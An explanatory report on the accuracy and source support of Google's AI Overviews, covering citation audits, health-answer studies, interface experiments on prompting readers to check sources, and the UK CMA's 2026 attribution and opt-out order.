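The researchers count the last three labels as unsupported, and these add up to 11.0% before rounding. People who reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts disagreed with two. But when the model split a sample of 100 answers into facts, it missed 273, about one in six. The 11.0% doesn't cover those missed facts.

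An unsupported claim can still be true. AXS may well sell Coachella tickets, for example. The researchers' software also didn't read pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar platforms, so a claim taken from a video would usually count as omitted. If such pages supported every doubtful claim in the answers that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, largely because weather forecasts had changed by the time the software read the cited pages. A claim can also match its source and still be false, as in 2024, when Google based advice about eating rocks on a satirical article.

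An 11% rate per claim can still affect most answers. If an answer makes eight claims and each has an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, the chance of at least one unsupported claim is

1 − 0.89⁸ ≈ 0.61

or about 61%. The AI Overviews in the audit averaged 13 claims, for which the same formula gives 78%. The actual share was 58%.

The formula's estimate is too high partly because claims in the same answer aren't independent. They draw on the same few pages, so if the software can't read one of those pages, or the model has misread it, several claims fail together. In 205 of the 7,491 answers, more than half the claims were unsupported. Differences in answer length also explain part of the gap. If half the answers had five claims and half had 21, the average would still be 13, but 68% of answers would contain an unsupported claim even if claims were independent.

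### Are the sources better than the links below?

Xu and colleagues rated websites on a credibility scale from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and crowd ratings of news sites. Sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, and sites on the first page of results for the same queries averaged 0.61. Nearly 30% of the cited domains were missing from the first page, and these scored slightly higher than the other cited domains.

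But this comparison overstates the AI Overview's advantage, because the researchers counted about 32 links per results page, half of them to social media and video platforms, and people mostly click the first few. The top link averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the AI Overview's citations on the same queries, and the top three links also scored slightly higher than the citations. A reader who would have opened the first result gains nothing in source quality by reading the AI answer instead.

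Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, reached a similar result for health. They compared the pages that AI Overviews cited with the top five ordinary results on six standard criteria, such as whether a page names a qualified author and discloses its funding. The cited pages did worse on four of them, though the differences were small. AI Overviews cited commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline more often, and hospitals and government health services less often.

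Aral and colleagues also found that AI answers cited less credible sites than ordinary results did, though their credibility ratings covered only about a fifth of the links. Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited more credible sites, and still found this when they repeated their analysis with ratings from the organisation Aral's team had used, so the choice of ratings doesn't explain the disagreement. The two teams used different queries in different years, and probably also counted different links as results.

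### How often the answers are wrong

Oumi, an AI company that sells tools for checking AI output, ran the best-known test of factual accuracy at the request of *The New York Times*. The newspaper's report appears in The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi entered 4,326 questions into Google and repeated the test after Google upgraded the underlying model.

| Date of test | Model | Correct answers | Correct answers that the links didn't fully support |
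|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Gemini 2 | 85% | 37% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 | 91% | 56% |

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI wrote to test language models. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Everyday questions are probably easier, so the 9% error rate may be too high for ordinary searches. The newspaper's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour may also be too high, because it applies that rate to Google's total traffic.

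Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. However, Oumi graded only the requested fact in each answer, so an answer with the right year counted as correct even if the next sentence contained a wrong detail.

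Oumi also found that the cited sources supported only 67% of claims, compared with 89% in Xu's audit. Part of the gap probably arises because Oumi checked each claim against the passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues checked the whole page. A fact two paragraphs below the linked passage could therefore count as supported in Xu's audit but not in Oumi's.

Errors are harder to recognise now that fewer answers are fully supported by their links. Out of 100 answers in February, nine would be wrong and about 51 would be correct but include a claim the links didn't support. A reader who took every unsupported claim as a sign of a wrong answer would be mistaken more than four times in five.

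*Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) compares AI answers with ordinary results on Chinese search engines, which the figures above don't do. It used yes-or-no questions. When the AI answers took a position, they weren't clearly more accurate than the ordinary results. They were right more than 82% of the time when the true answer was yes, and less than 60% of the time when it was no. If Google's answers have the same tendency, they would be least reliable when someone asks whether a false rumour is true or whether an unsafe food is safe.

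### Health answers

In the most recent of these tests, Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 health questions into Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians list what a good reply to each question should contain and which mistakes it should avoid. A language model graded the AI Overviews against those lists. On a sample of earlier gradings, the model agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another.

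The AI Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points and stated errors for 11%, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that nearly half of what they told people was false. The physicians had written their scoring lists for long chatbot replies, so a short summary was bound to lose points. On questions about emergencies, the AI Overviews sent people to care with the right urgency 95% of the time.

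93% of the AI Overviews passed a general check for false statements, but that check missed a good deal. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the AI Overviews for those questions made that claim. One such claim was advice to monitor blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Physicians named these claims where they expected trouble, so the 22% isn't an error rate for health searches in general. The questions were also long, with a median of 31 words, although the main results held for the shorter ones.

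Answers with citations scored about the same for accuracy as answers without them, and answers better supported by their cited pages were no more accurate than the rest. The researchers estimate that the cited pages supported about 57% of the statements that had citations, plus or minus roughly 12 percentage points. In Xu's audit, 95% of health claims had support, but that figure comes from only 74 AI Overviews on trending queries.

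Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, looked for errors by comparing AI Overviews with featured snippets on the same results page. They ran 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025, and 322 of the results pages had both. The two disagreed on about a third of those pages. In 19% of cases they gave different numbers, for example on how long baby acne lasts. In 2% they directly contradicted each other, for example on whether feta cheese is safe in pregnancy. A wrong answer to that question can expose someone to listeria and a miscarriage. Most of the remaining disagreements were about conditions or the severity of a risk.

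When an AI Overview and a snippet disagree, at least one of them may mislead, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Two different ranges for baby acne, for example, might both come from respectable sources. Hu and colleagues also found that only 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of snippets advised readers to consult a health professional. They acknowledge that nobody has settled which questions need such advice, and a question about when babies start to smile presumably doesn't.

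The same audit gives some support to Google's statement that it withholds answers it expects to be poor. The researchers found 157 AI Overviews that Google had included in the code of results pages but hidden from users. Of these, 16% had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. The hidden answers also disagreed with the featured snippet about twice as often.

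### When checking pays

This table applies the earlier rule to a film's release date and a drug dose. Checking is worthwhile when p × d × L > c, where p is the chance of an error, d is the chance that visiting a source would expose it, L is the loss from the error, and c is the time the visit takes, here one minute. The 9% is Oumi's error rate for February 2026, and the other numbers are invented.

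| What the reader wants to know | p | d | L, in minutes | p × d × L | Worth a visit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film's release date, to settle an argument | 9% | 0.5 | 5 | 0.2 | No |
| The same date, before a trip to the cinema | 9% | 0.5 | 120 | 5.4 | Yes |
| A drug dose, if an error means a day in hospital | 1% | 0.5 | 1,440 | 7.2 | Yes |

The dose is worth checking even though the table assumes a much lower chance of error for it than for the film. On these numbers, the reader could reasonably skip checking only if fewer than about one answer in 720 had such an error. The two film rows show that the stakes depend as much on the reader's plans as on the subject, and Google can't see those plans when it decides whether to show an AI Overview.

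The value of d depends on how the mistake came about. Late in 2025, according to The Star, a Toronto data analyst asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a *Daily Mail* headline about his death. Anyone could spot that error by glancing down the page. Another AI Overview denied any record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma in the Classical Music Hall of Fame but linked to the hall's own list, which included Ma, so readers could find the error by clicking the link.

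The AI Overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. It cited a Facebook post with no opening date, an inexact travel blog, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so a reader who opened all three could still have been unsure.

Opening a citation also does little to correct omissions, which made up most of the lost points in the health test. For a drug dose, a pharmacist or the leaflet in the box may be worth the extra time. Even for plain errors, 0.5 is probably too high, because in Kim and colleagues' experiment only 37% of people who opened a source after a wrong answer ended up with the right answer. Using 0.37 instead would not change any verdict in the table.

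The rule supports the service view for many searches. When a mistake wastes only a few minutes, answers that are right nine times in ten on hard questions are good enough to use unchecked, and checking a source wastes the reader's time. The service view is much weaker for searches about medicines, money and law, where even a small chance of serious harm far outweighs a minute saved.

Between these extremes, the decision to check depends on p, which readers can't see for a given answer. Suppose a quarter of AI answers have a 30% chance of being wrong and the rest have a 2% chance, for an average of 9%. A mistake would waste 15 minutes, and d is again 0.5. A reader who knows only the average expects a check to save 0.7 minutes. Since checking takes a minute, she never does it. If she could pick out the riskier quarter, she would check those answers, since each check would save 2.3 minutes on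 average.

Readers may know that a subject is disputed or that news is still breaking, which are clues that an answer could be wrong. The most visible clue on the page is whether the answer has citations, but the health test suggests that this is almost no help in judging accuracy. Repeating the search may help, because Google can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same question seconds apart. But two matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because both may come from the same mistaken page.

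### What a correct answer can leave out

A reader can lose something even when every claim in the AI answer is true. Aral and colleagues found that AI answers linked more often than ordinary results to the 1,000 most visited websites, and less often to smaller ones. To arrive at their finding that AI answers are less varied than ordinary results, they used a language model to turn every sentence or bullet point of an AI answer, and every extract in a list of results, into a string of numbers that represents its meaning. The variety score is

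variety = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs

where similarity is 1 for two items with the same meaning.

One writer's sentences resemble each other, so the researchers had another model paraphrase a sample of both AI answers and ordinary results to even out the style. The gap in variety got larger, so style doesn't explain it. Irrelevant results might, because a list of ten often includes a page about something else, which raises the variety score without helping the reader. The lost variety matters more for a question such as whether to have knee surgery, where an accurate summary of the usual advice may leave out the experience of patients who regretted it.

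The finding about smaller websites is less certain. Xu and colleagues found that citations in AI Overviews came from a wider spread of sites than the links on the results page. The five most common sites received 20% of citations but 47% of first-page links. The first pages in that study had many links to social media and video platforms, and half of the queries were about sport. Aral and colleagues mostly used ordinary questions from older collections, and their dataset covered 243 countries. AI Overviews may therefore widen the range of sites for some searches and narrow it for others. Both teams measured what Google displayed, and most people read only part of that.

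## Which changes to the page lead people to check more

People skip worthwhile checks when checking takes too long or when nothing makes them doubt the answer. Better links make checking quicker, and warnings give readers a reason to do it. But references also make an answer look reliable to people who never open them, and warnings can make people distrust correct answers without checking them. Most tests of these changes used chatbots or mock results pages, and few recorded whether people compared an answer with its source.

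### Moving the AI answer down

If the AI answer were below the first few links, people would see other sources before they read it. The closest test is an experiment on debated health issues, with 2,004 participants, in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. Whether a summary stressed benefits or harms, it moved people's attitudes in that direction, compared with pages that had no summary.

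Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes further than summaries in the middle, by 0.15 of a point when they stressed benefits and 0.26 when they stressed harms. Only the difference for harms was statistically significant by itself. Position made no significant difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Assuming equal numbers of people saw the summary in each position, a summary in the middle had about two-thirds of the top one's effect on attitudes when it stressed benefits, and about half when it stressed harms.

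Moving an answer down therefore seems to weaken its influence without removing it. People may have compared the lower summary with the links they had just read, or they may have paid it less attention. On Google, AI Overviews that were already lower on the page did not measurably reduce clicks to other sites, but Google had chosen which ones to put there, so their position may not be the reason. Moving them all down would inconvenience people who want a quick fact, especially on phones, where they would have to scroll past several links to reach it.

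### Hiding the answer at first

A collapsed AI answer would show only a heading until the user opened it. Google already hides the end of long answers behind "Show more", but the main claim stays visible. A stricter design would ask users what they think before showing the answer.

Both ideas have a precedent in a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos. The 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in each meal to lower its carbohydrates, with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before seeing the advice and could then revise their choice. Others had to wait for the advice or click to see it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the advice and an explanation appeared straight away. But they still followed it sometimes, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

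The experiment measured reliance, and participants had no sources to open. They could also make a guess by looking at the meal, but someone searching for the side effects of a medicine may have no basis for a guess, so requiring one would do little except delay them.

A newer experiment, reported in *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), gave 261 people a search results page and one health question each, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. One group saw ten links. Another also saw an AI Overview that the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer. The last group saw the same kind of wrong overview beside a chatbot that refused to answer the question and instead coached them in checking, with suggestions such as investigating a source or looking for better coverage.

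The chatbot didn't significantly increase the share of correct answers or how often people searched or opened pages. Many had thoughtful conversations with it, but chatting took time away from the results, and some wanted a faster route to an answer. The researchers had planned for the whole study to take about seven minutes, which left little time for both chatting and reading results. The chatbot also had access only to what people told it, not to their searches or results.

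Coaching worked better in *Althea* (2026), which tested a fact-checking tool. In the first of two rounds, people who used the tool's guided mode scored about 1.4 to 1.5 standard deviations above the control group on all five checking strategies the researchers tracked. They reported about the same mental effort as people who used a mode that summarised the fact-check. But people who open a fact-checking tool have already decided to check something, while most people reading an AI Overview have not.

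### Links beside claims and previews on hover

Two experiments by Jiangen He and Jiqun Liu compared ways of showing the same sources. Participants asked a chatbot about a policy issue, such as universal health care, and wrote a short essay. Every layout had small citation links in the text, but the layouts differed in where they showed the sources' titles, site names and extracts: in a collapsed list that opened with a button, in a preview that appeared when the mouse rested on a link, in a list below the answer, or in a sidebar level with the claims the sources supported.

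*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) tested 394 people, including a group that saw no sources. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested another 372, who also had to cite at least four sources and watch a video on how to open them. The table shows averages per person over a whole conversation of at least four questions.

| Layout | Hovers over source details, 2025 | Clicks on sources, 2025 | Times a source was opened to read, 2026 | Seconds spent reading sources, 2026 |
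|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed list | 3.8 | 0.85 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Preview on hover | 5.2 | 0.32 | 1.2 | 23 |
| List below the answer | 26.7 | in between | 2.2 | 41 |
| Sidebar beside the claims | 24.0 | in between | 2.6 | 52 |

People hovered far more over sources that were always visible than over sources in a collapsed list, but they didn't click them more. Some of the hovering may have been accidental, because visible sources take up more of the screen.

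He and Liu suggest that deliberately opening the collapsed list commits people to reading, but their own figures make this doubtful. In the 2026 experiment, people with the collapsed list clicked the small links in the text about four times each but clicked sources in the list less than once every two conversations. Because the titles were hidden, clicking a link may just have been the easiest way to identify the source. The result is also weak evidence about the effect of collapsing an AI answer, since the answer was in full view throughout.

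The task seems to have mattered at least as much as the layout. People opened sources about four or five times as often in the 2026 experiment as in the 2025 one, whether they saw the collapsed list or previews. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is loose, but the requirement to cite sources in an essay, which Google can't impose on its users, probably explains much of the increase.

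With previews, people may click less but still check as much. In the earlier case, an answer had a 9% chance of being wrong and an error would waste 15 minutes, but a one-minute visit to the source wasn't worthwhile. A five-second preview that exposed only a fifth of errors would be worthwhile, because it would save about 16 seconds on average. These numbers are invented, and a preview helps only if its extract covers the claim in question. Previews that appear on hover also need a mouse, so phones would need another design.

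In the 2025 study, a sidebar that put sources beside the claims was the only layout that significantly increased people's agreement with the claims about their topic, compared with showing no sources. The researchers tested many combinations of layout and outcome, so this result may be due to chance, but it is consistent with visible sources persuading people who don't open them. In the 2026 study, layout had no significant effect on trust.

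The sidebar did help some people combine sources in their essays, according to a language model's grades. Sidebar users scored higher than people with the collapsed list when their conversations had more than about 22 citations, and lower when they had fewer. Participants saw about 26 citations on average, so the typical person gained little.

*Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested citations that readers can open in stages, first to an excerpt from the source and then to the evidence the excerpt cites. In a laboratory study, people who revised AI-written claims with these citations made substantially better revisions than people who used a chatbot that answers questions about research papers. Both groups put in similar effort. As with the essays, the task gave participants a reason to read the sources. The design could make checking more productive for people who have already decided to check,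 but it is less clear that it would persuade others to start.

### Marking doubtful passages

Marking doubtful answers could help readers check the ones that most need it. The coloured measurements in Spatharioti and colleagues' study prompted people to ask useful follow-up questions, although the colours Li and Aral used lowered trust overall. *When Should I Trust This?* cites another experiment in which highlighting uncertain text made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more of the correct ones.

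How much it helps to mark answers as doubtful depends on what readers do when they see the mark. Suppose nine answers in 100 are wrong, and the search engine marks 20 answers, including six of the wrong ones. If readers open a source for every marked answer and spot half of the errors, they catch three errors in 20 visits, or about one every seven visits. Opening a source for all 100 answers would catch about one error every 22 visits. But if readers reject every marked answer without checking, they avoid six wrong answers and lose 14 right ones. Trust ratings would fall whether readers checked the marked answers or rejected them, so the ratings can't be used to tell which they did.

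In the same study, eight people aged 16 to 29 were interviewed about such marks. Some took "85% confidence" as the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the source. One participant assumed that a very confident system had already double-checked its answer, so they wouldn't need to. A label meant to guide checking could therefore lead people to check less, which would be reasonable only if the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

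The researchers then showed 5,151 people chatbot answers on gardening, mathematics or medicine, with different confidence labels, source labels or no label. The labels had small effects on trust and perceived accuracy, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People who know whether an answer is correct no longer need a label, but on Google they often never find out. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever the label, so labels may have the least effect where mistakes are most serious. The experiment did not measure whether people went on to check the answers.

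### Letting people turn the feature off

With a permanent off switch for AI summaries, users would no longer have to select the "Web" filter for every search. In *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen conclude from their experiment that the summaries don't make search more satisfying, so the average user would probably lose little by turning them off.

However, the people who used a switch to turn off AI answers would probably be warier of AI than most, and some of them already scroll past the AI answer. Those who accept answers without checking have the least reason to look for the setting. People who turned the feature off would visit more sites but not necessarily check more, since many would read one page and believe it. A switch may be worth offering simply because it gives people a choice they currently lack, but it would do little to reduce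 unchecked answers.

### What the UK required and what Google changed

On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of AI answers, and gave its reasons in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Publishers can withhold pages both from the training of Google's models and from grounding, in which a model draws on pages to answer a query. Google must not lower their ranking in ordinary results for doing so. Most of the order took effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold single pages from grounding. The order applies to answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has said it will offer the opt-out worldwide.

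The opt-out is mainly about publishers' income, and the CMA expects it to strengthen their position when they negotiate payment with Google. It wasn't designed to make readers check more, but it could affect checking indirectly. If a publisher withholds a page from the AI answer, the page can still appear among the links below, where it would be a more independent check than a page the model had used. But if many reliable publishers withdraw, the answers may get worse.

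The attribution rule bears more directly on source checking, because one of its stated purposes is to let people test whether an answer is true. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must take "reasonable steps" to attribute content clearly and accurately, and must give users a clear way to reach that content. Google may also take account of user experience, "design aesthetics" and the variety of sources.

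Many respondents to the CMA's consultation wanted stronger wording, such as a duty to make attribution "prominent". Google replied that no rule was needed and that the draft might force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA made the duty more specific but declined to prescribe a design, because people can reasonably disagree about the best one and a fixed format could hinder improvements. That caution is sensible, given how differently layouts performed in He and Liu's experiments, but it also means Google could comply with a layout that hardly anyone uses to check sources.

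The CMA also dropped a proposal to make Google provide measures of how accurate its AI answers are. Google had objected that the figures would reveal sensitive information to rivals and be useless to publishers. The regulator accepted that singling out Google could put it at a disadvantage, and said it had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less accurate than those of comparable services. Google must instead explain how it ensures and measures accuracy. Readers therefore still won't have an official error rate to help them decide when an answer is worth checking.

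To judge whether the order works, the CMA plans to look at publishers' traffic and their deals with Google. For attribution, it may count the links in AI answers or gather evidence on users' trust. Neither would measure whether people check sources more. In its announcement, the CMA presented proper attribution as a way "to boost consumer trust", but references can also raise trust in wrong answers. Both measures would improve if Google added links that made people trust the answers more, even if nobody opened the links.

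In 2026, Google added more direct links and fuller previews to AI answers. That November, it published a document on attribution and accuracy, which Schwartz reported on nine days before the UK order took effect. The order requires Google to explain both subjects, so Google probably wrote the document at least partly to comply.

In the document, Google says it shows links "where they're most helpful to people as they explore a topic". It chooses them by balancing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a variety of sources. Google picks pages that support the answer, which it calls corroboration, so the links are little help when the source itself is wrong. In that case, a link to a credible page that disagrees would be more useful. If the preview showed the disagreement, it would alert even readers who didn't open the link.

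The UK order may produce better data. Google has to give publishers figures on how people engage with their pages in AI features, and the CMA expects it to label visits that come from those features. A health agency could then see how often people open its page from an AI answer and, with its own software, how long they stay. It would still have to ask visitors whether they came to check the answer.
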